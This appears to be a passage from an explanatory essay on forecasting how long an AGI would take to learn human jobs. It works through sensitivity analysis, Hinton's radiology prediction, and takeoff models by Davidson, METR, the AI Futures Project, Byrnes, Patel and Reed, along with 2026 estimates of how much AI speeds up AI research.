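Even as a measure of performance, the horizon depends on how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech found a much gentler fall in their workplace tasks than in METR's data, which come mostly from software and research. In METR's data, a model's success rate at a given task length must rise by about 8 percentage points to double the length of task it completes half the time. In the MIT data, near a success rate of 60%, a rise of about 2 points doubles the task length. So when MIT FutureTech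 reports that task length doubles every 2.7 months, success at a given length rises by only about 2 points in that time. Both doubling times measure the progress of AI companies, not the speed at which an AI learns a job, and both depend on the choice of tasks.

Researchers could adapt METR's method to test learning by giving a model successive tasks from the same company and measuring its time horizon with and without the records of its earlier work. The difference would show how much the model had gained from its experience at the company.

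### What the results say about e

The games allow a rough estimate of e for one narrow kind of learning. The best student gained 7.33 points per attempt and Opus 5.5 gained 5.22, so the model needed about 1.4 times as many attempts for the same improvement. Against the five best students, the ratio is 0.9. GPT-5 Mini's ratios are 4.0 against the best student and 2.5 against the best five. An e of 10 or more therefore looks too high for the strongest current systems when they can reread everything they have done and get immediate, exact feedback.

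The ratios are only approximate, since going from 40 to 60 may be easier than going from 60 to 80, and the strongest agents had higher averages than the students. Applying the ratios to jobs also means extrapolating from five or ten attempts at a game to work that people take years to learn. A complete record of ten games fits into a context window, but a record of an accountant's training would not. It would have to be condensed into notes, which many of these systems did badly.

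Whether a learner keeps improving matters as much as how fast it improves at first. An agent might learn the firm's filing system twice as fast as a trainee (e = 0.5) but stop getting better at judging clients long before it reached the expert threshold. The small gains at poker and disease studies could be early signs of such limits, or the agents might have needed more problems than the benchmark contained.

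An AGI, by definition, would have to overcome nearly all of these limits, perhaps by changing its weights as it worked. None of the agents in these experiments did that, so their results set neither an upper nor a lower bound on an AGI's e. Using an e of 1 for accountancy assumes that a result from short games carries over to a whole job, while using 10 assumes that tacit skill is much harder for machines to learn. No experiment described here has counted how many tax returns an AI and a human trainee each need before a firm can trust them to work alone.

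## Testing how far the estimate can move

The inputs to the conversion formula are mostly guesses. To see how much the guesses matter, a forecaster can run a sensitivity test, which means changing the inputs and recording how much the estimate moves. The test below starts from the earlier example, in which an AGI needs 0.68 years, or about eight months, to learn a job that takes a person four years to learn.

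### One input at a time

Each row changes one input and leaves the other three at their base values.

| Input | Base value | Favourable end | Unfavourable end | Learning time (years) | Longest ÷ shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience multiplier (e) | 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 to 6.8 | 33 |
| Speed-up (s) | 10 | 100 | 3 | 0.43 to 1.33 | 3 |
| Pooling gain (p) | 3 | 30 | 1 | 0.32 to 1.48 | 5 |
| Waiting share (w) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.96 | 2 |

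The ranges are illustrative. Their endpoints don't come from a survey or experiment, and a forecaster with better evidence should replace them. Some are easier to defend than others. A speed-up of 3 fits METR's remark that agents are typically several times faster than people, and 100 is not far above the ratio of a language model's writing speed to a typist's. A pooling gain of 30 would take 900 copies if the exponent a were 0.5, but 810,000 if it were 0.25. An e of 0.3 would mean learning from roughly a third as many attempts as the strongest agents needed in the text games.

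The experience multiplier affects the estimate by far the most. The speed-up covers just as wide a range, 33-fold, but changes the estimate only threefold because faster thinking doesn't shorten the time spent waiting.

With all four inputs at their favourable ends, the AGI learns the job in about 5 days. With all four at their unfavourable ends, it takes about 29 years. The second estimate is about 2,200 times the first, roughly twice the product of the factors in the last column, because the inputs affect one another. For example, pooling matters more when a job involves a lot of waiting and the AGI thinks quickly. In the base case, raising p from 1 to 30 cuts the learning time by a factor of about five. If w is 0.6 and s is 100, the same change cuts it from 2.4 years to five weeks, a factor of 25. Testing only one input at a time would therefore understate how much pooling can matter.

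### Drawing the inputs at random

Learning times of five days and 29 years both require every input to push the estimate in the same direction, which may be unlikely. A Monte Carlo simulation gives some idea of how unlikely these extremes are. It picks a random value for each input, calculates the learning time, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of learning times.

Suppose that each input has a 50% chance of taking its base value and a 25% chance of being at either end, and that the inputs are independent. There are then only 81 combinations, so we can calculate exactly what a long simulation would settle on:

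| Result | Learning time |
|---|---|
| About one answer in ten is shorter than | 6 weeks |
| Median | 8 months |
| Mean | 2.8 years |
| About one answer in ten is longer than | 9.6 years |

The chance of getting all four unfavourable values is one in 256. The simulation is therefore more useful than the two extremes for showing where most of the answers lie. The mean is four times the median because the long answers lie much further out than the short ones. So two forecasters with identical beliefs could report an "expected" learning time of eight months or nearly three years, depending on whether they used the median or the mean.

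These results depend on the inputs being independent, which they probably aren't. A better learning algorithm could improve several of them together. An AGI that learned more from each record would need fewer examples, benefit more from other copies' records, and be able to use old files in place of some live cases. In the extreme case, where all four inputs always moved together, the chance of a 29-year answer would rise from one in 256 to one in four. The median would still be eight months, so a forecaster who looked only at the median would miss the increase.

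Other links between inputs make extreme answers less likely. For instance, an AGI might think longer about each example, which would lower both e and s. An e of 0.3 with an s of 3 gives 0.4 years, and an e of 10 with an s of 100 gives 4.3 years. That is an 11-fold range, compared with 33-fold when e changes alone.

A simulation also assumes that its formula is correct. If the tax accountant's job includes the sequence of four quarterly estimates, nobody can learn it in less than a year, but 59% of the answers in this simulation are below one year. Running it a million more times would make the 59% figure more precise without correcting those impossible answers.

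### What measurement could fix

Estimates of learning time are fragile because nobody has measured the inputs, forecasters disagree about the competence threshold and compare AI with different things, and the AGI will use a learning algorithm that nobody has seen.

Experiments could help most by measuring the inputs. If a trial established that e was 1, and the other inputs stayed as uncertain as before, the middle 80% of answers would run from about three months to a year and a half. The longest would be six times the shortest, down from 83 times. If the trial instead established that s was exactly 10, the longest would still be about 39 times the shortest. Counting the corrected tax returns that an AI and a trainee each need would therefore narrow the estimate far more than measuring tokens per second again.

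The forecaster has to choose the threshold, so no experiment can settle it. With the other inputs at their base values, the two-year figure for training an accountant gives an estimate of 0.34 years, and the seven-year figure gives 1.2 years. Standards near perfection can change the estimate more. Suppose the four years in the base case bring a person to 80% of full performance, and she improves along one of the two learning curves that agreed at that point. At a threshold of 99%, the AGI takes 1.9 years on one curve and almost 17 on the other.

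The missing algorithm is harder to allow for. Estimates of the computation it will need differ by a factor of more than a trillion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued in 2023 that something fundamental was missing from AI, and that it wasn't clear whether this was one thing or several. Researchers might have to change the network's design, the way it learns from data, or something outside that approach. If so, a trial would measure e only for today's agents, and the forecaster would have to guess how much of that value carried over to later ones.

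The same essay warns against judging a technology by the one version a forecaster happens to imagine. A 1920 *New York Times* editorial declared spaceflight impossible because a rocket in a vacuum would have nothing to push against, overlooking that a rocket could push against its own exhaust. The conversion formula carries a similar risk because it assumes an AGI would go through the same experiences as a human trainee, only much faster. An AGI that learned differently might not need most of those experiences.

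### A new technology or a new immigrant

Many forecasters would skip the formula and ask how long something similar took in the past. Byrnes has pointed out that the answer depends heavily on what they count as similar. If AGI is like a new technology, people will take decades to integrate it into the economy. If it is like a skilled immigrant who arrives educated, ambitious and familiar with how the society works, integration will take years, months or even weeks. The immigrant still needs some training on the job, but she finds opportunities for herself.

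Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the first comparison. Factories first used electricity to replace their steam-powered drives, and only later learned to redesign the whole manufacturing process around it. The essay adds a recent example of how slowly large companies move. The business case for videoconferencing and remote work was much the same in 2019 as in 2023, but companies did not reconsider their habits until the pandemic forced them to.

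Substitution can be much quicker. A writer in the same discussion as Byrnes wanted decorative initial letters for his website and had been asking artists about prices. He expected to spend thousands of dollars and months on correspondence. When AI image generators became good enough, he stopped looking for an artist that night. He had no workflow to redesign, because he was buying a finished product and didn't mind who made it.

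These comparisons measure different things. Electricity took decades mostly because people had to rearrange their work around it, whereas an immigrant does much of the adapting herself. Which comparison fits better depends on whether the employer or the AI will have to adapt. An AGI that can learn nearly any job is closer to the immigrant, though being able to learn a job doesn't guarantee that it will take the initiative or be allowed into the workplace. Byrnes thinks AI of this kind is still a paradigm shift away and doesn't claim to know when it will come.

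Even the immigrant comparison leaves a wide range of estimates. One sceptic in the discussion asked whether a typical immigrant really integrates within months. An immigrant can get by on odd jobs almost at once, but very few run an important desk at an investment bank soon after arriving. An immigrant accountant might know bookkeeping perfectly and still have to learn the new country's tax code.

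### The objection to multiplying probabilities

Some forecasters list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this and estimated a 0.4% chance that AGI will be able to do nearly all valuable work by 2043. Christiano objected that this made success depend on too many separate conditions, when doing very well in one area could make up for doing badly in another.

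His analogy was the sum of five normally distributed numbers. The sum has a 50% chance of being above its mean, but someone who thought all five numbers had to be above their own means would put the chance at 1/2⁵, or about 3%.

The same mistake is easy to make with learning time. In the simulation above, each input has a 75% chance of being at least as good as its base value. The chance that all four inputs are that good is 0.75⁴, or 32%. But the chance that the job takes 0.68 years or less is 51%, because a high speed-up can offset a poor pooling gain, and a low e can offset poor values of almost any other input.

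Sanders replied that he and his co-author did not believe what the analogy attributed to them. They had multiplied conditional probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. According to the essay, a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than ours does, so their probability for that step is much higher than it would be otherwise. They also thought such a world would be more prone to war and heavy regulation, which lowered their probabilities for other steps.

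In a section that asks whether their framework is a trick, they name two ways such a calculation can go wrong. It can overlook alternative routes to the same outcome, and it can mistakenly use unconditional probabilities. Their example of the second is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be well above 50%.

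They invite readers who think some of the steps will succeed or fail together to keep their estimate for the least likely one and set the others to 100%. They also reran the calculation with a deadline of 2100 and got 41%, as evidence that the method can produce a high number. This version leaves out learning speed, because an AGI invented in 2060 or even 2070 would have time to train for nearly every job by 2100.

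This defence works better against the charge that they ignored correlation than against Christiano's point about compensation. They allowed for compensation in one step, the cost of running an AGI, by combining the full range of possible software needs with the full range of possible hardware. Christiano withdrew part of his criticism after reading that passage. But they treated learning faster than a person as a condition that the AGI either meets or doesn't. By the essay's figures, a system that arrived in 2030 with a high-school education could finish learning in 2042 even if it learned no faster than people do.

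The estimate may also count learning speed twice. When Christiano asked what the first probability in the list referred to, Sanders said it was the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with "realistic amounts of time and compute". An algorithm that needed thirty years to learn a job would arguably already fail that test, yet the essay applies a separate 40% for learning speed.

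Sanders thought the product was so small precisely because they were uncertain about each step. But ten steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all succeeding, and twenty have about a 1% chance. A forecaster can therefore lower the estimate just by dividing the same process into more steps, unless the conditional probabilities rise to match. For learning time, it is safer to avoid pass-or-fail steps and calculate with the full range of each input.

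### The radiology forecast

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is a rare example of a prominent prediction about AI and one occupation that has nearly reached its deadline. In 2016 he told an audience that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five to ten years and that people should stop training them. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, distinguishes the prediction from the advice. He recalls that nobody on the stage disagreed, including two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio.

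Whether the prediction came true depends on the threshold. Deena Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that in 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By that standard, Hinton's prediction came true years early.

Models do less well in hospitals than on tests. According to Mousa, a model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital it wasn't trained on, partly because hospitals use different equipment and record their data differently. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Most models also look for a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to consult dozens of them to cover a day's work.

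Trials of an earlier generation of software had already proved misleading. In the 1990s, radiologists who used computer aids to read mammograms did better in trials than those who didn't, and by 2010 clinicians used the aids for about 74% of American mammograms. But researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from ordinary clinics found that the clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

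A radiologist's job also includes much more than reading scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which hospital radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, teaching, and talking to other doctors and sometimes patients. If software had done all the image reading, each radiologist could have done about 1.6 times as much work, and the hospitals would still have needed most of them. Radiologists who read scans from home all day probably spend a larger share of their time on interpretation.

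Allyn-Feuer and Sanders blamed Hinton's error on missing details of this kind. They quote Fischer on several others besides the rare conditions that a radiologist can recognise after one example. A radiologist has a three-dimensional picture of the brain in her head and knows how the brain moves when something hits it. One of the first things she judges is whether anything about a structure feels wrong, which is a different task from sorting images into categories, as a program does. Every hospital is different, and none shares its data freely. In the terms used for the tax accountant, Fischer was describing tacit and firm-specific knowledge, which Hinton had not counted.

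The essay suggests that this bias is general, because work looks simpler to people who don't do it. It cites a 2016 survey in which AI researchers expected machines to take longer to do AI research than to do all human tasks. Those answers can't both be right, since AI research is a human task. The researchers presumably knew the details of their own job much better than those of other jobs.

Radiologists are doing well in 2026. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports that the number practising in the United States rose by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, or from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports 7,469 open positions in May 2026 and an average salary of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Their caseloads grew by 25% between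 2018 and early 2025. A student who started medical school in 2016 despite Hinton's prediction would be finishing her training in about 2026, during a shortage.

Radiologists also use a lot of AI. Of the 1,357 medical devices with AI that the Food and Drug Administration had approved by early 2026, 1,041 were for radiology, according to Eadicicco's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). Radiologists told Eadicicco that they use AI to decide which scans to look at first, sharpen images and help summarise reports. Roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some form, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*.

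Not all of this is evidence of what AI can't learn. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and that an ageing population needs more scans. Mousa adds that many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. A perfect artificial radiologist would face the same rules, so the number of working radiologists would not show whether one existed. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace a great many radiologists now. The AuntMinnie article quotes him in order to disagree, but employment figures would not settle the dispute. A better test would be to send an AI and a newly qualified radiologist to a hospital that neither had seen, and count how many corrected scans each needed to reach the hospital's usual accuracy.

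Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he also thinks he overestimated the speed of change but was right about the direction, since AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate. That may be fair, but a forecast about reading images could not support his advice to stop training for the whole job of radiology.

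The radiology case is weaker evidence about AGI than about forecasters. Software that answers one question about one kind of scan is like electricity in Byrnes's comparison, because people have to fit it into their work and it can't ask a surgeon what she needs to know. The case does show how a forecaster can be right about a task and wrong about the job, and be unable to tell the two apart because he never said which he meant.

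### Reporting an estimate

A forecaster can't remove most of this uncertainty, but can report it in a way that lets other people use the estimate and eventually check it. Four rules would help:

- State the threshold, along with the exact job and what the AGI knows at the start. Many of the old forecasts about self-driving cars are hard to grade because nobody specified whether a pilot taxi service would count.
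- Give a range and the probability that the answer falls inside it. If the range comes from a simulation, say which inputs were independent, and say whether the central figure is a median or a mean.
- Name the input that moves the answer most, so that a reader who disagrees about it can redo the calculation.
- Say in advance what observation would change the estimate, and by how much.

A report for the example might read as follows. An AGI with a general education has an 80% chance of taking between six weeks and ten years to become a fully productive tax accountant, with a median of eight months. This assumes that the inputs are independent and that the work contains no fixed sequence of quarterly estimates. The experience multiplier accounts for most of the spread. If a trial found that the system needed three times as many corrected returns and live cases as a human trainee to reach the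 same error rate, the base case would rise from eight months to about two years.

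## Adding learning time to a takeoff forecast

A takeoff forecast needs two learning times. The time AI takes to learn AI research determines when it can start building better AI, which could then do the research faster. The time it takes to learn other jobs determines when most of the economy changes. A forecaster who uses a single figure for all jobs gets only the later date, and may wrongly assume that nothing dramatic can happen before then.

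As an invented example, suppose a laboratory builds an AGI at the start of 2030. At its original pace, the AGI would need six months to learn AI research and five years to learn the slowest jobs. The feedback loop in AI research can then start in mid-2030, no matter how long the AGI would need to become a good nurse or tax accountant.

AI research may well be one of the first jobs an AGI learns. An AI company already has the records, tools and experts, and it can put its own system to work there without anyone else's permission. Much of the work is programming, where feedback often takes minutes. But a large training run can last months, and even many copies of the AGI would have to wait for the result. The AGI might need many such results to learn which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call research taste. It might therefore become an excellent programmer within weeks but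 take much longer to get good at directing research.

The loop could also start before any AGI exists, because developers already train their models to program and do research. The AGI's learning time would then cover only the other jobs.

### How acceleration shortens the remaining learning

Once the loop is running, better AI might learn the remaining jobs faster. Suppose the remaining jobs would take three years to learn at the starting pace, but the pace doubles every six months. The AGI then finishes in 1.2 years, by which time it is learning about five times as fast as at the start.

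The calculation adds up a growing pace. If the pace doubles every d years, then after t years it is 2^(t/d) times what it was. The learning done by time T is the area under that curve, (d/ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1). Setting this equal to L, the years of learning left at the starting pace, gives:

T = d × log₂(1 + L × ln 2/d)

With L = 3 and d = 0.5, T is 1.18 years. If the last of the three years is waiting that nothing can speed up, the first two years of learning take 0.96 years and the total is about two years.

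| Pace of learning doubles every | All three years can speed up | One year is fixed and comes last |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 years | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Never | 3 years | 3 years |

The total depends on when the waiting happens. If the fixed year comes first, the pace has quadrupled by the time it ends, so the other two years of learning take less than five months and the total is 1.4 years. If the AGI can do all its other learning during the wait, the total is one year.

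Steady acceleration also makes the estimate less sensitive to the experience multiplier, e. If all learning could speed up, a tenfold increase in e, from three years of learning to thirty, would make the total only 2.3 times as long, or 2.7 years. A high e should therefore not be too reassuring. But the doubling of learning speed every six months is an assumption, and it is hard to see how better algorithms could sustain it for jobs whose feedback arrives quarterly.

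### Three years from 20% to 100%

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy presents the best-known model of takeoff. It measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain, such as a plumber diagnosing a faulty boiler. Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. At 5%, a single success such as driving might be enough to count as the start of takeoff, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

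Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a gap by the speed at which it is crossed. The gap is how much more "effective compute" it takes to train AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. Effective compute is the product of software quality, the computation a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), but he finds anything from one to eight plausible.

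If human investment alone increased effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year, closing the gap would take eight years. A fuller model of investment, with more bottlenecks, raises the estimate to about 12 years. If AI automates part of the research and the wider economy as it improves, the estimate falls to about five years. When Davidson drew the inputs at random, the median was 2.9 years. His final estimate had a median of three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

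In this model, "readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. If that year includes the time an AI spends learning a firm's work, the definition already allows for a short learning time. The eight-month estimate for accountancy would fit within the year, as would 59% of the answers in the earlier simulation. But if the AI needed 6.8 years, accountancy would not count as readily automatable, even though the AI could eventually learn it. An AGI as defined here might therefore fall well short of Davidson's end point.

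The one-year allowance also puts the forecast dates for takeoff before the changes in employment. Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033, and organisations always needed the full year. AI would then be doing 20% of tasks in 2031 and all of them in 2034. Measured by employment, takeoff would still last three years, but it would start and finish a year later.

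Davidson assumes that research on AI software and hardware is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In many of his simulations, AI has already automated most of that research by the time it can automate 20% of tasks in general. The median time from 20% to 100% is longer for research tasks (4.3 years) than for the whole economy because the automation of research starts much earlier, before AI has much effect on other work.

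The model leaves out the data and practice environments that AI needs, as well as delays between developing and deploying it. These are the parts of AI progress that slow learning on the job would affect. Davidson's final estimate of three years includes an adjustment for the delays, which he judged rather than calculated.

### What later models assume about learning

The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not extend to most jobs. It treats programming and research taste as one skill and leaves out the economy's effect on AI progress. METR says the model forecasts when research will be automated, not how quickly AI would improve afterwards. METR also notes that takeoff could be faster than the model suggests if research taste far beyond human level made AI development much more efficient.

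The AI Futures Project, the group that published AI 2027, has updated its model several times in 2026. The model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using for coding. A later milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A simplified version of the model uses three numbers to predict when an automated coder will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes coding at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 2 - 1 = 1 to 20 - 1 = 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. None of the three numbers measures how long AI would take to learn a job other than coding.

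The full model also covers the later milestone, but it treats learning only indirectly, by assuming that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, guesses that modelling data separately would delay the automated coder a little. The test for general expert-level AI allows some time for learning, since the AI gets three months to prepare, with a large technology company's resources, before it has to be able to do 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Herd was asked about the same share of jobs and thought that reaching it could take years.

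Two changes in 2026 account for time spent waiting. The model now simulates the training run that developers need before they can benefit from better software, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead also adjusts his own forecast for unknown steps that must happen in sequence, giving a 25% chance that takeoff must last at least six months. He also adjusts it in the other direction, because automated chip design and production could make very long takeoffs less likely.

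Forecasts for coding can also change separately from forecasts for other work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A LessWrong commenter on the update gave dates close to Lifland's, but expected the automated coder slightly sooner and general expert-level AI slightly later. The commenter therefore treated progress in coding as slightly less informative about other work than Lifland did.

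### Byrnes: a better learner arrives almost at once

Byrnes thinks most of these models describe the wrong kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that a new kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's than to a language model's, will become the dominant approach. Once it can do anything that clearly looks like progress towards AGI, he expects developers to need only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years, to reach superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He says AI 2027 assumes millions of person-years of research for the same gap.

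Byrnes's main reason is that the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful quickly and then have trouble going beyond what people know. A brain-like learner would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did, and would look unimpressive until it had solved most of the difficult problems. By then, Byrnes argues, it would need little more research to pass human level. He doesn't rule out a single training run that goes from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within a week.

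This superintelligence would still have a lot to learn. Byrnes imagines asking it about cryptocurrency, a subject its training never covered. It would spend a day reading and experimenting with the code, the equivalent of months or years of human study, and would then understand the subject more deeply than any expert. Someone who wanted an AI for industrial design would also not need a research project to adapt it, because the AI could work out how to do the job itself.

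Cryptocurrency is a favourable example because nearly everything about it is in text or code. In the conversion example, accountancy still took about five months to learn with a thousandfold speed-up, and almost all of that time was spent waiting for clients and colleagues. Byrnes's learner might need far fewer live cases than a human trainee, but a day spent reading about cryptocurrency isn't evidence that it would.

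Byrnes answers an objection like Christiano's, that an AI's usefulness would grow gradually because developers could use its speed and ability to copy itself to make up for its weaknesses before it reaches human level. He replies that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive work but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be.

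Slow feedback from real jobs may be one reason to add learning time to a takeoff forecast. An AI could be brilliant at mathematics and still need years of experience to run a hospital. But by Byrnes's definition, it could be superintelligent without knowing how to run a hospital, as long as it could figure out how. His estimate of two years or less is for how long developers would need to build the learner, so we can infer little from it about how long the learner would then need before it could do every job.

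### Patel: the learning itself is the explosion

Patel expects ordinary work to drive takeoff. In his 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that once copies of an AI can pool their experience of different jobs, there might be "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even if AI never designs its own successors. The model they share could become superintelligent without further progress in algorithms. A takeoff forecast would then depend mostly on how quickly AI learns ordinary jobs and how well the copies pool what they learn.

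Greenblatt thought this reasonable but pointed out that such learning might need a lot of computing for each example, which would slow it down. He also roughly calculated that if a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, a training run of 10²⁷ operations, which he expected soon, would cover more than 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that learned as efficiently as the best human learners, with the same amount of computation as the brain, would then become vastly superhuman almost immediately. This result depends on a low estimate of the brain's computation. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 10³⁰ operations per lifetime, the same run would cover a thousandth of one lifetime.

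Patel also expects plenty of notice. AI companies have a reason to release innovations quickly, so he thinks the public will see an early, faulty version of learning on the job before anyone builds one that learns as well as a person. Byrnes expects little notice for his new kind of AI. It would need so little computing that its developers would be under little pressure to earn revenue, and their engineers could improve it instead of preparing it for customers.

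Both could be right about their own kind of AI. Companies that spend billions on language models need customers, and a small group with cheap hardware might not.

### Reed: general superintelligence needs real problems

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) agrees with Patel that AI has to learn from the economy, and argues that automated research can't replace that learning. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed thinks that AI improving itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at tests without gaining much ability at most real work.

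Reed observes that AI systems become good at what they can practise. Programming is unusual because the internet holds vast amounts of code. For most other work, it holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps themselves. Reed compares training on such material to teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, getting AI to its current level at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most jobs now lack training data, as coding would have without the internet.

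He argues that more efficient learning doesn't solve this, because a learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. He doesn't think simulation will solve it either, because researchers who don't understand a job can't tell whether a simulated version teaches the right thing. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. A more speculative argument, which he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information about what customers want doesn't exist until they choose between real products, so even a very intelligent simulator couldn't produce it in advance.

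Reed's example is the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and the other players make it useless within five minutes. He expects much the same to happen to a superintelligence when it leaves a data centre after a year of improving itself there.

The obvious answer is that a good learner would adapt quickly once it was out in the world. Reed asks how automated researchers could develop such a learner, or tell which of two learning algorithms was better, without a varied set of real problems. This objection seems too strong. The experiments with unfamiliar text games measured how quickly agents improved, without needing customers. Byrnes's example of the human brain also counts against the objection. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain that evolved on the African savannah, so learning ability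 can transfer to problems very different from those that shaped it.

Reed's argument works better against an AI that arrives already expert at everything. If the facts it needs exist only in the world, it needs some contact with the world to learn them. But we can't tell from his argument how much contact a very good learner would need, and it could be two weeks in some jobs and ten years in others. He accepts that AI companies could avoid waiting for customers by recreating parts of the economy themselves, for instance by building factories and fitting the workers with cameras and sensors, but he expects this to be slow and expensive too.

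### Automated research first

Others expect AI to automate research before it learns well on the job, and expect the automated research to then solve that problem. Kokotajlo argued in a 2025 reply to Patel that progress in algorithms speeds up once AI programs better than any person, and again once AI can do all of the research. An innovation that seems due in 2032 might then arrive later in the year that the automated programmer does.

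Greenblatt, who thought developers could make up for inefficient learning, also expected AI to fully automate AI research before it could match the best human learners. On this view, AI can have a high e in general and still learn AI research early, because developers put the most effort there.

Whether the loop then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, measured by the number of human researchers. Software has probably improved faster. In Forethought's model, this means that progress by automated researchers would accelerate even as their work got harder.

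The comparison gives some support to the expectation of a fast loop, but the human researchers also had more computers every year. Some of the improvement may have come from running larger experiments, so a million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might get less done than the historical trend suggests.

Reed's objection also applies here, because a loop can accelerate while improving the wrong thing. Automated researchers might also perfect language models without finding the different kind of learner that Byrnes thinks AGI needs. But Reed accepts that coding is an exception to much of his argument, since an AI company is its own customer and can see whether its code works, so his position is compatible with a very fast loop in AI research. His disagreement with Kokotajlo is about how much of that speed carries over to other jobs.

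### What laboratories and customers report in 2026

The 2026 evidence on AI's contribution to AI research consists mostly of estimates of how much faster people work with AI. The AI Futures Project cites Anthropic's surveys of its own employees, in which the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The surveys aren't quite comparable, because the earlier figure is the median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo also suspects that employees overestimate the benefit.

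Other estimates are lower:

| What someone estimated | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up in coding at Anthropic, April 2026 | Anthropic's employees | 4 times |
| Speed-up in coding at AI companies | Kokotajlo | 2 times |
| Speed-up in all labour on AI research | Greenblatt | 1.7 times |
| Speed-up among developers in a study | METR | 1.04 to 1.2 times |

METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. The estimates also cover different work. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it four times faster, the researcher's whole job would go only 1.6 times faster. So the Anthropic employees' estimate of 4 and Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 could both be about right.

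Epoch AI tried to measure the change from outside, using the code repository for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It used language models to estimate how long an engineer without AI would have needed for each contributor's work on a given day. The share of days in a high-effort group rose from 7.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026, up to mid-June. Epoch AI says this suggests a gain from AI but doesn't prove one, because nobody timed an engineer doing the same work without AI.

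None of these figures measures the share of AI research that AI does. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments reconsider any plan based on a slow timeline if AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. AI companies are best placed to measure that share, but the report warns that competition may make them reluctant to publish it. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers checked it.

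To measure AI use outside the laboratories, the AI Futures Project relies on revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, though the forecasters expect growth to slow soon and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold. This growth shows that customers are buying far more AI, but not how many firms use it or what share of their work it does. A company that pays for a pilot project adds to revenue even if the AI never learns a job there. Some of the money also comes from programmers, whose work is closest to AI research.

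Even wide use of AI would be weak evidence that it is replacing workers, as radiology shows. A fourfold speed-up and tenfold revenue growth measure different things, so comparing them can't show how far AI research is ahead of other work. A better comparison would use one measure for both, such as the share of working hours that AI has taken over at AI companies and at a sample of ordinary firms.

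### How much warning there would be

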